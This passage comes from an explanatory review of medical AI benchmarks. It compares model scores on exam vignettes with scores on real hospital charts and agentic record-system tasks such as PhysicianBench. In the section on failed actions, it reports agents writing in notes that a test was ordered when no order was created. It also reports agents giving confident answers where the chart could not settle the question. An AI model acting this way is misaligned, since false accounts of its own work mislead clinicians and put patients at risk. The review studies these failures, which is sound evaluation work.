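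No doctor would change a diagnosis because the answer options were reordered, so any large drop in a model's score after reordering suggests that the model relied on a shortcut. Giving a model the options without the patient's information is a more direct test. The model then has almost nothing to apply clinical knowledge to, so a score well above chance must come mostly from the options or from memory. The results of replacing the wrong options are harder to interpret. GPT-5's fall to 20% could mean that the original options contained a cue, or that the new ones happened to fit the text as well as the right answer did.

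Doctors could also take the test without the images. GPT-5's result would look like ordinary clinical judgement if doctors scored about 38% on the 175 *NEJM* questions, but not if they scored 20%.

Even a reasonable guess from the patient's history can mislead an agent when the image contradicts it. Mercor (2026), a company that sells training data to AI developers, describes a question about a skin complaint in which the history mentioned wrestling and a rural area. GPT-5.5, two recent Gemini models and a Qwen model wrongly chose doxycycline, a treatment for Lyme disease, on every run. When Mercor removed the history and left only the photograph, the six models it tested chose the right answer in 21 of 30 runs. This is a single question chosen by a vendor, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. But removing the image would not have revealed this mistake, because the models did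 better without the history.

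## Diagnosis from written cases and from real charts

If written cases make diagnosis too easy, scores should fall when models work from real charts. In some studies they fall by more than half, and in others they barely change. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) got both results in *MedGuideX* when they tested the same four general-purpose models on two sets of written cases and two sets of hospital records.

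| Model | Exam questions | Published case reports | Records of four abdominal diseases | Records of emergency visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 55.0% | 85.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88.9% | 52.5% | 90.1% | 24.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 79.3% | 23.6% | 74.6% | 34.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 34.3% |

GPT-5 scored 87.4% on the exam and 33.7% on the emergency visits, but 85.1% on the abdominal records, which are just as real as the emergency visits. It scored only 55.0% on the published case reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better on the abdominal records than on the exam. Whether the records are real therefore explains only part of the difference. The information the model has to find and how closely its answer must match the key seem to matter at least as much.

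### Asking for the results

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues assembled the abdominal records in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024). The records cover 2,400 patients from the MIMIC-IV database who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and were found to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). In the easier version of the test, which Shen and colleagues used, the model receives everything needed for a diagnosis at once. In the harder version, it starts with only the history of the illness and has to request examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports before it gives a diagnosis.

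At the time, the database's rules barred the use of its records with commercial services, so Hager and colleagues tested only models built on Llama 2, some of which matched the original ChatGPT on medical exams. Three of them could attempt the harder version, in which they had to ask for information. The best, OASST, correctly diagnosed 67.8% of patients when it had all the information and 54.9% when it had to ask. Accuracy fell by 11 and 13 percentage points for the other two. On a subset of 80 patients, four hospital doctors beat the models by 16 to 25 percentage points on average when both had full information.

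The models also made mistakes that a doctor would be unlikely to make. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of low laboratory results as low, even with the normal range beside each result. Accuracy also varied with the amount and order of the information, which is a problem because a chart has no correct reading order. Showing the models only the abnormal laboratory results helped, but a person or another program would have to select those results first.

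Newer models have largely closed this gap when they receive all of a patient's information at once. DeepSeek-V4 scored 90.1%, about the same as the doctors in Hager's study, who averaged between 87.5% and 92.5% on 80 patients. Even Qwen3.5-4B, less than a tenth the size of the Llama 2 models, scored 80.4% in Shen and colleagues' tests.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the harder version. Its agents had to request the findings for 546 emergency admissions, drawn from the same database and covering Hager's four diseases and eight others. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed 91.7% correctly. The team's own system, Decision2Care, assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly and took about two seconds per patient. The team selected its patients differently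 from Hager, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 55% to over 90%.

The Claude agent's overall accuracy of 91.7% depends heavily on Hager's four abdominal diseases, which account for 383 of the 546 patients. The agent was right about 96% of those patients and 82% of the rest. It identified only 53.3% of the pneumonias and 40.0% of the bleeds around the brain, although there were just 21 patients with pneumonia and 7 with bleeds.

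Imaging reports probably make the abdominal cases easier than they sound. In Hager's data, 791 of 957 radiology reports for appendicitis directly described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. An agent that requests such a report has little left to work out. Doctors rely on radiologists too, so the cases are a fair test of whether an agent knows what to ask for, but they do not show that it could reach the diagnosis without the radiologist. Because the cases are past admissions, an agent can see only the results of tests that the treating doctors ordered.

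Bao and colleagues also cite an earlier study, led by Dyke Ferber of the twenty-case oncology study, in which four physicians worked up 290 admissions from the set that supplied most of these patients and diagnosed 77.6% correctly. Decision2Care's accuracy was 84.6% when adjusted to the same mix of diseases. Current agents therefore appear to be at least as accurate on this task as doctors who work from the same records.

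One mistake has persisted as models have changed. In 2024, Meditron diagnosed most of the cholecystitis patients with "gallstones" and did not mention inflammation. Of Decision2Care's 144 wrong answers on cholecystitis, 103 were the same mistake. The answer is close, but gallstones alone often need no treatment, while an inflamed gallbladder usually requires hospital admission. Giving credit for such answers can raise a score considerably.

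### One code or five guesses

The emergency visits on which GPT-5 scored 33.7% come from *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 25,174 notes about 3,437 patients, who made 3,984 visits to the emergency department of a large academic hospital. The patients arrived with 395 different complaints, so a model has to choose among many possible diagnoses. The 2026 version of the paper tested eight models. The best, GPT-5.2 Thinking, gave the exact billing code for the final diagnosis in 39.9% of visits and the right broader category, out of 530, in 45.1%.

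Mehandru and colleagues conclude that every model is wrong more than half the time under realistic conditions. That may be too harsh, because billing codes are an imperfect standard for grading diagnoses. If a patient goes home with unexplained chest pain, the code may be "chest pain", and a model that names a likely cause will be marked wrong. The team also doesn't report how well doctors predict the same codes.

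Another result from the same study seems inconsistent with the 45.1%. GPT-5.2 Thinking reportedly got both the diagnosis and the decision to admit or discharge right for 80.3% of 2,258 sicker patients and 51.7% of 1,027 less sick ones. That makes about 2,340 correct diagnoses, but 45.1% of 3,984 visits is only about 1,800. The study must have defined a correct diagnosis differently for the two results.

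GPT-5.2 Thinking did much better when it could choose from a list. For 194 cases, emergency doctors wrote down three to five possible diagnoses, and the model ranked them as each new finding arrived. It put the right diagnosis first 70.1% of the time. When it received all the findings at once, it chose the right diagnosis from five options in 61.9% of cases. The order and amount of information may therefore still affect newer models, although the instructions also differed between the two tests.

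Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, got a much better result from an older model, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. They tested it on 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To choose the patients, they drew 80 cases at random from a two-week period, all from patients admitted to general medicine or intensive care, according to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024).

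For each patient, o1 and two specialists in internal medicine read the same text from the record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. They did this at three stages: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission. Two other doctors scored each list from 0 to 5 without being told who had written it. A 4 or 5 meant the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

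| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

With 76 patients, these percentages are imprecise. The Wilson interval for o1 at triage is 56% to 77%, and for the better physician it is 44% to 66%. The intervals overlap, but the difference could still be real because o1 and both physicians assessed the same patients. An analysis that accounted for this found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. Two physicians are also a very small sample, and neither was an emergency specialist. Another pair might have done better or worse.

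The grading was careful but imperfect. The two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. They had decided each patient's true diagnosis beforehand, after reading the whole record, including follow-up visits. Brodeur and colleagues say the blinding succeeded, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. But the first grader correctly identified the source of 15.2% of the lists, so nearly all of that grader's guesses were right. Knowing the source could have influenced that grader's scores for about one list in seven.

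The text of the records was unprocessed, but the researchers chose which parts to supply at each stage, so o1 did not have to search for anything. According to the preprint, the triage data included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes included the treating doctors' reasoning and plans. The score of 81.6% at admission therefore partly reflects the ability to pick up a colleague's conclusion. The comparison with physicians is fair because they had the same information. It is most informative at triage, where the notes contained the least and o1's lead was largest.

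Giving a second opinion is also only part of emergency medicine. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected that o1 had not made decisions in real time or managed any patients. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often must decide whom to treat first, and where, before they know the diagnosis.

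The study also allows a rough comparison between written cases and charts, since both were marked on the same scale. On 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the closely related model o1-preview listed the right diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time. That is seven points above o1's score for the emergency patients at admission, a difference that could be due to chance. The journal's cases involve much rarer diseases, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that accuracy drops sharply on real notes.

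### Why the results differ so much

| | Bao and colleagues | Mehandru and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 546 admissions, each with one of 12 diseases | 3,984 emergency visits of all kinds | 76 emergency patients, all admitted |
| What the model received | The history, then whatever it requested | Notes from the record | Selected notes from three stages |
| What counted as correct | The diagnosis recorded for the admission | The exact billing code | The right diagnosis, or one very close, among up to five |
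| Best score | 91.7% | 39.9% | 67.1% at triage, 81.6% at admission |
| Doctors' score | 77.6%, on a related sample | None for the codes | 50.0–55.3% at triage, 69.7–78.9% at admission |

Better models explain most of the improvement on Hager's abdominal diseases, but they cannot explain why o1 did so much better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is about a year newer. Stricter marking probably explains some of that difference, since GPT-5.2 Thinking had to match a single code while o1 could list five diagnoses. Near misses in the coding had a small effect, as accepting the broader category added only five points to GPT-5.2 Thinking's score.

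The difference in patients probably matters too. Brodeur's patients had all been ill enough to admit, and graders could use later visits to establish their diagnoses. Many patients in *ER-Reason* went home, some presumably without a firm diagnosis.

Doctors' disagreement also limits how high a score can reasonably go. In *ER-Reason*, two emergency doctors used a five-point scale to judge how much each new finding should raise or lower the likelihood of a diagnosis. They chose the same point 52.6% of the time, close to the 54% for Brodeur's graders. These figures measure agreement on fine gradations, so they do not mean that doctors disagree about half of all diagnoses, but they make it risky to read 39.9% as a failure without knowing what a doctor would score. Either asking several emergency doctors to predict the codes from the same notes or marking the models' answers on Brodeur's scale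 would settle that.

The choice of hospital may also explain the high scores on real charts, though nobody has tested this. All the high scores on real charts in the table come from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, which supplied both Brodeur's patients and the MIMIC-IV data. Its notes may be unusually clear, or the models may handle its style of notes especially well. Repeating both kinds of test at several hospitals would show whether the choice of hospital matters.

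Adam Rodman co-wrote papers on both sides of this disagreement. He is a senior author on the *Science* study by Brodeur and colleagues and also an author of *ER-Reason*, which mistakenly describes the *Science* results as coming from curated cases rather than real documentation.

### What a score of 44.8 means

Rodman also worked on BRIDGE, a large set of tests built from clinical text. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* (2026) reports that the best of 95 models scored 44.8% on it, though it had scored as high as 92 on medical exams.

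The two numbers measure different things. *BRIDGE*, a preprint by Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) that tested 52 older models, describes 87 tasks in nine languages. Of these, 68 use text from health records or case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. Some tasks require a diagnosis or another label, but others require skills that an exam mostly doesn't test, such as extracting every symptom from a note, assigning billing codes or writing a summary.

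The best scores without examples ranged from 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another to 9.9 for coding. They were 69.5 for classifying text, 34.7 for summaries and 18.4 for answering questions. The overall score is the average across all 87 tasks, so adding more coding tasks would lower it even if no model got worse.

The tasks also use different metrics. The score for classification is the percentage of correct labels. Extraction uses an F1 score, which falls if the model misses items or adds wrong ones. Summaries and free-text answers use ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that the answer shares with a reference text. If the reference for Ruth Hallam's vignette is "Hyperkalaemia due to lisinopril and spironolactone" and a model writes "Spironolactone and lisinopril have raised her potassium", the model would score only a little over 20 out of 100, even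 though the two mean the same thing.

Some of the shortfall comes from unfamiliar instructions. When Wu and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro five worked examples of each task, its overall score rose from 43.8 to 55.5. Five examples cannot teach a model much medicine, but they can show it what the answer should look like. The team acknowledges that the overall score is inconsistent because it averages different metrics. They also acknowledge that they have no human baseline, so how a doctor would score is unknown.

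BRIDGE is still useful for comparing models on a particular task. A hospital that wants help with coding should worry about the 9.9. But the difference between 92 and 44.8 does not measure how much accuracy a model loses on real charts.

### Before the test results arrive

A finished vignette also leaves out the hardest part of diagnosis, because it usually includes the results that reveal the answer. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) divided 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, into steps. They first asked 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, for a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain the symptoms), then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

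The models usually got the final diagnosis right, but their failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open.

The marking makes this failure rate sound worse than it is. Each question asked the model to select every option that applied, and one missing or extra option counted as a failure. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would fail about 80% of such questions, because it would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85 to the power of 10). This marking is much less strict on questions with a single right answer. On the study's accuracy measure, which evidently gave partial credit, differential diagnosis scored about 21 points below final diagnosis, which is a substantial weakness but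 much smaller than the failure rate suggests.

The team also left optional reasoning settings off and had a single medical student mark each answer, which may have lowered the scores. Doctors did not take the test, and they might have failed many of the same questions. The cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and that could have raised the scores.

This result is compatible with the findings from Brodeur's emergency patients, where o1's advantage over the physicians was greatest at triage. A model can be good at including the right diagnosis early on without being better than doctors at listing the other conditions that ought to be ruled out. Brodeur and colleagues checked for omissions in a set of written cases, 18 of which had diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. In the typical case, o1-preview listed 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better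 than GPT-4 or the doctors.

Real records also show how much diagnosis depends on test results. When Bao and colleagues asked Decision2Care for a diagnosis from the history alone, it was right 59.3% of the time, compared with 86.5% after it had requested tests. A vignette that supplies all the results would show only the higher figure. When the team withheld two pancreatic enzyme results, accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. One missing result, like Ruth's potassium, can therefore affect accuracy more than the choice of model.

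### Choosing a model by its exam score

Exam scores might still be useful if the models that do best on exams also do best with patients. In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' scores on standard medical question sets. MedQA, the exam question set that Shen and colleagues also used, was the best predictor of what they call clinical performance, with a correlation of 0.59. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The medical question sets correlated more strongly with one another, at about 0.79 on average.

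Of the 702 clinical results, 545 (78%) came from vignettes, quizzes or board exams rather than patients' charts. The 0.59 correlation therefore mainly measures how well one written test predicts another, and the correlation with performance on charts could well be lower. Kim and Yoon found weaker correlations for communicating with patients, managing their overall care and extracting information from clinical text, tasks that are closer to an agent's daily work than exam questions are.

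The individual correlations are also crude, because each task included only 3.6 models on average. With three models and no ties, this kind of correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Averaging over many tasks helps, but a hospital choosing between a few leading models cannot rely on the average to hold for its own task.

In Shen and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V4 scored highest of the four general-purpose models on the exam and on the abdominal records, but lowest on the emergency visits. Choosing a model by exam score would therefore have worked well for the abdominal records but badly for the emergency visits.

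Even a perfect correlation between scores on written cases and scores on real charts would not measure the size of the drop. If every model lost 50 points on real charts, their order would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. A hospital needs to know which model is best and also whether that model is good enough to use.

### When the format makes a system look worse

Systems can perform poorly on written tests too. Mehandru and colleagues describe a dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, researchers found that the service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. For example, it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

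David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera replied that the study's exam-like format was very different from how people use a medical chatbot. They blamed the failures on the format rather than the model's ability.

Their objection is plausible, since in an ordinary conversation a chatbot can ask whether someone is struggling to breathe before it gives advice. But conversation can also make the task harder, because a frightened patient may leave out the symptom that a case writer would have put in the first line. To find out how much the format contributed to the 52%, researchers could present the same emergencies both as written cases and through people who describe them in their own words, and have the same doctors judge the advice.

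## Finding, ordering and documenting inside the record system

The diagnosis tests in the last section only required the model to give an answer. An agent in a record system also has to do things like order laboratory tests, make referrals and write notes for the next doctor. The laboratory rejected Ruth Hallam's latest potassium sample. To help her, even an agent with the correct diagnosis would have to work out from the chart which medicines she takes, send the laboratory an order for a repeat test and record why it was needed.

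*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the chart and writes back. The agent has 14 tools: nine search the record, one saves files, and four create prescriptions, appointments, messages, or test orders and referrals. A task takes 27 tool calls on average.

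The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, an average of 6.7 each, and an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to pass the task. A program checks whether an order is in the record, and a language model grades reasoning and notes against a list of required points. Some checkpoints combine the two methods.

### One task from start to finish

One task is about a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol. She takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it, and has written to her clinic about fatigue, unstable blood pressure, a fast heartbeat and a poor appetite. The agent, acting as her endocrinologist, has to find the cause of the deficiency, decide whether the dose is high enough, write a plan and arrange any referral.

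Treatment depends on the cause. In primary adrenal insufficiency, or Addison's disease, the adrenal glands themselves fail, and patients usually also need fludrocortisone to replace aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt. This patient has the secondary form, in which the glands get too little stimulation from the pituitary but still make aldosterone, so fludrocortisone is unnecessary and can cause high blood pressure and low potassium.

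Liu and colleagues reproduce a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 tool calls. The agent began with broad searches for a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and vital signs. Her adrenal condition was on the problem list only as "Adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", code E27.40. The agent then tried narrower searches, many of which returned nothing. A search for E27.4 did not find the E27.40 entry, and a search for E03 missed her hypothyroidism, coded E03.9. The server evidently required the exact code. An agent that had made only those two searches could have concluded that she had neither condition.

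The cause was in a telephone note, which described "known secondary adrenal insufficiency" and attributed it to steroid eye drops and opioids. The agent found the note and called it very informative, but then wrote a plan for Addison's disease that included starting fludrocortisone. Its main evidence was high renin, which rises when the body lacks aldosterone. But the patient's aldosterone was not low, and she was taking valsartan, a blood pressure drug that can raise renin.

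On the benchmark's website, Liu and colleagues list the task's six checkpoints and report that the agent passed two. In the paper, they identify a failure of each of the four kinds of checkpoint, so the two passes in this table are inferred by elimination.

| Checkpoint | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause, current dose, hormone results and vital signs | Retrieved them, but left the recorded diagnosis out of its plan | Failed |
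| Judge the current dose and identify the form of the disease | Noticed that the dose was low, but chose the wrong form | Failed |
| Propose a new dose | Raised the morning dose from 10 to 15 mg | Passed |
| Order a cardiology referral | Mentioned a referral but did not order one | Failed |
| Say what to do if she does not improve | Included further steps in the plan | Passed |
| Write a complete and safe plan | Recommended fludrocortisone | Failed |

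Liu and colleagues describe the missing referral as an urgent one that the agent named but never ordered. In the printed part of the plan, however, the agent suggests cardiology only if the patient's blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. On that reading, the agent deferred the referral, contrary to the answer key, rather than forgetting to order it.

The instructions also helped the agent a good deal by telling it to consider whether the disease was primary or secondary and by giving the usual dose range of 15 to 25 mg a day.

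### How many tasks agents complete

Liu and colleagues ran 12 models three times on every task. The table shows six of them.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3% | 30.4 |

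If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance of passing every task, it would pass only about 10% of them on all three runs. It passed 28%, so some tasks must be much easier for it than others. The published figures fit only one split, in which it passed 28 tasks on all three runs, 21 on two, 13 on one and 38 on none. GPT-5.5 therefore does about a third of the tasks correctly only some of the time.

The ±1.2 that the paper reports beside the 46.3% measures the variation between runs. It leaves out the larger uncertainty from having only 100 tasks. The Wilson interval for a single run with that score is 37% to 56%.

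Liu and colleagues report no score for physicians, which makes the 46.3% score hard to judge. Each reference answer started from a specialist's real reply, and 11 physicians reviewed the tasks to check the answer key, but they did not attempt the tasks. Even a good specialist would fail a task by leaving out one expected item.

*MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) reran the 100 tasks in October with some newer models. GPT-5.5 was still the best of the eight models tested, at 38%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 17%. With added software that tracked the agent's progress and prompted it to verify its actions, the two scores rose to 45% and 22%.

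These figures are not comparable with the original ones. Tang and Wang's measure is supposed to credit a model if any of three attempts succeeds, yet GPT-5.5 scored 57.4% on nominally the same measure in the original study. The set-up or the scoring must differ.

In the rerun, the share of subtasks a model completed was a poor guide to the share of whole tasks it passed. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 78.1% of subtasks and GPT-5.4 completed 77.7%, but GPT-5.4 passed 33% of whole tasks and Claude passed 17%. Claude's failed subtasks must have been spread across more tasks.

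### Orders that exist only in the note

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints into four kinds.

| Kind of checkpoint | Share of GPT-5.5's failures | Average share, 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| Clinical reasoning | 42.5% | 50.4% |
| Placing orders and taking other actions | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Writing the note | 28.1% | 18.4% |

They conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck. The table doesn't quite establish that, because it shows each kind of checkpoint's share of all failures, not how often each kind fails. Three of the six checkpoints in the adrenal task test reasoning. If the other tasks have a similar mix, reasoning would account for half of all failures even if every kind of checkpoint failed at the same rate.

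In the closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, most reasoning failures were incomplete answers or near misses, where the agent had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Outright wrong conclusions, like the one about Addison's disease, were rare. Many failures in the notes followed from an earlier mistake.

In most of the failed actions, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. This is a serious fault in a record system. A chatbot only has to recommend a repeat potassium test, and its reader knows that somebody still has to order it. But if an agent writes in its note that it has ordered the test, Ruth's doctor will probably wait for a result that isn't coming.

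Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the chart. It described one patient as not taking a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 more often copied the actual data into its answer and covered more of the required items. Liu and colleagues attribute its lead to this consistency rather than to better medical knowledge.

### Twenty-seven steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 27 steps, each step succeeds 97% of the time independently of the others, and a single failure spoils the task. The agent will complete 0.97^27, or 44%, of its tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, it will complete 76%. A test of single steps could easily miss that two-point difference, yet it raises the completion rate by 32 points. Completing 95% of tasks would require each step to succeed 99.8% of the time.

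The 44% is close to GPT-5.5's actual score, but this doesn't mean GPT-5.5 gets 97% of its steps right. The number of steps varies, with models averaging from 16 to 42 calls per task. The formula also assumes that extra steps can only lower the chance of success. Yet GPT-5.5 made many more calls than Claude Opus 4.6 on the tasks where it outperformed that model, probably because each extra search is another chance to find a missing fact. Extra calls aren't enough by themselves, since Kimi-K2.6 made the most and passed 17% of tasks.

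Real steps aren't independent either. In the adrenal task, one wrong conclusion led to errors in both the assessment and the final plan. When failures cluster in the same task, the same number of failures affects fewer tasks, so the formula can overestimate how many tasks fail.

Agents can also repair some mistakes. When a tool call fails in PhysicianBench, the software returns an error message and the agent can try again. If an agent made mistakes on 3% of its steps but noticed and corrected half of those mistakes, it would complete about 66% of 27-step tasks instead of 44%. But an agent can't correct an omission it hasn't noticed. And outside a test, a pharmacy may fill a wrong prescription before anyone cancels it.

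*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the difficulty of finding data from that of working over many turns. The same models answered the same questions in three ways: in a single reply with the complete chart, as agents with the complete chart, and as agents that had to search for everything. When the evidence for a question was all in one place, most of the drop in performance came from working over many turns, and having to search made little difference.

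The result was the reverse for listing a patient's diagnoses, where the evidence was spread over many visits. GPT 5.3's F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.137 higher when it searched the chart itself than when it was given the complete chart at once. Working in steps therefore helps with some tasks and harms others, which a formula that only multiplies error rates cannot show.

### Single actions and single questions

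MedAgentBench, the test with the potassium order described earlier, has 300 tasks, most of which need only one action. *ClinEnv* (2026) describes the tasks as "atomic and pre-specified". When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of the tasks, according to Stanford HAI.

The best scores are now above 90%. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Cura 1T* that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.3% and GPT-5.5 89.4%. Their own company's model, Cura 1T, scored 94.0%. They kept the benchmark's tasks out of the model's training data but used its benchmark scores to decide which rounds of training to keep, so its 94.0% may be slightly too high.

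The remaining failures are often clerical. The model that Cura 1T started from frequently chose the right action but wrote an entry that lacked a required field or had the wrong code, so the server rejected it. Changing the software around the model can also help. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that adding a memory component raised GPT-4.1's score from 91% to 98%.

GPT-5.5's 89.4% here is consistent with its 46.3% on PhysicianBench, because a model that passed each checkpoint 89.4% of the time would pass all of 6.7 checkpoints 47% of the time. The same calculation gives 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it scored 6.0% on PhysicianBench. Part of that gap could come from the different software the two teams used to run the models. In any case, Gemini's high score on single actions did not predict whether it could complete a long task.

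FHIR-AgentBench tests agents on finding and interpreting data, but not on taking actions. Liu and colleagues describe it as a set of 2,931 clinical questions about records in FHIR format, with separate scores for retrieving the right entries and answering correctly. Separate scores are useful because an agent can find the right entry and still misread it.

FHIR entries are easy to misread. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A medication request shows that someone ordered a drug, not that the patient received it. A result with the status "entered in error" is not a negative result. The status of a completed visit is "finished", so an agent that searches for "completed" visits will find none.

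Cuturrufo and colleagues tested the last of these on 225 simulated patients. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, had to label a claim about the patient as supported, refuted, contradictory or lacking evidence, and cite the entries that justified the label. When they added a sentence explaining that FHIR uses "finished", the share of fully correct answers rose from 40.7% to 51.3%.

But on the cases where the record lacked evidence, the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3% with the hint. Without it, some searches had failed, and the agent had been right only by accident when it reported a lack of evidence, because it hadn't examined the relevant entries. Once it could find those entries, it often misinterpreted them. An agent can therefore look careful because its search returned nothing, and it would get credit on a test that grades only the final label.

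### What agents leave out

Agents that search long records omit facts much more often than they invent them. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, using 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. The questions came from the records of 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each, and the team can generate new questions from later records.

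The best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.7, included 78% of the facts in the reference answers. The typical reference answer had five facts, so even the best model missed about one per question. In a sample of 50 questions covering different models and methods, 99.2% of the facts the models stated were faithful to the chart.

The 78% figure probably understates what the models can do. Cahoon and colleagues generated several acceptable answers to a question, to reflect differences between clinicians, and found that scoring against only one of them had been too strict. A reasonable doctor might also leave out some of the missing facts.

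Letting the model run its own searches did not improve its recall. A simpler method, in which a program selects the passages closest in meaning to the question and passes them to the model, did at least as well. The share of the facts that Claude Opus 4.7 included was eight percentage points lower when it searched as an agent than when it received as many recent notes as it could read at once. An agent may therefore not be the best tool for answering questions about a chart, although a hospital that also wants the orders placed still needs one.

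### Right answers from poor investigations

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents reach their answers. Clinicians developed 25 questions for auditing a chart, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. The team, mostly from Scale AI, applied each question to 30 patients in MIMIC-IV, giving 750 cases. The agent can answer yes or no, or say that the data are missing or that the evidence is medically ambiguous.

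The 16 systems tested were right in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Chatrath and colleagues then counted a correct answer only if the agent had avoided every shortcut the question writers prohibited. Scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points, and the ranking changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 72.7%, close to the leaders, to 57.9%.

In an accompanying article, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a patient with cirrhosis who became confused, as can happen when a failing liver lets toxins build up. The question was whether the record established what had triggered the confusion. The patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears the toxins, which is a plausible trigger. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, which can become infected, and nobody had sampled it.

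The reference answer was that the data were missing, because nobody could rule out the most dangerous trigger. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway. Seven of them treated normal blood, urine and chest tests as ruling out an abdominal infection. The same error would be dangerous with Ruth, whose most recent valid potassium result was normal but is five months old.

All 16 systems were too ready to answer. When they should have said that the record could not settle the question, they gave a firm answer 21.3% to 55.3% of the time. They made the opposite mistake, declining to answer when the record was sufficient, in only 7.3% to 16.5% of cases. Repeating the question helped little, because a system that was wrong usually gave the same wrong answer again.

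Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, which were produced by three language models given the full criteria. All three models agreed on 556 of the 750 cases, a majority decided another 183, and clinicians settled only the remaining 11 directly. On a sample with clear labels, the reference answers matched clinicians' independent judgements 91% of the time. The team also chose patients to include many unclear cases, so an agent might score higher on routine audits.

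The newest models do better on related work, but still fail often. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 tasks with real health data, including auditing records for errors and reading scans. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% and GPT-6 Astra completed 50.7%. The tasks involve no ordering or note-writing, and agents pass many of them only by getting several answers right, so the scores can't substitute for results on PhysicianBench.

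### Drafts for a doctor to check

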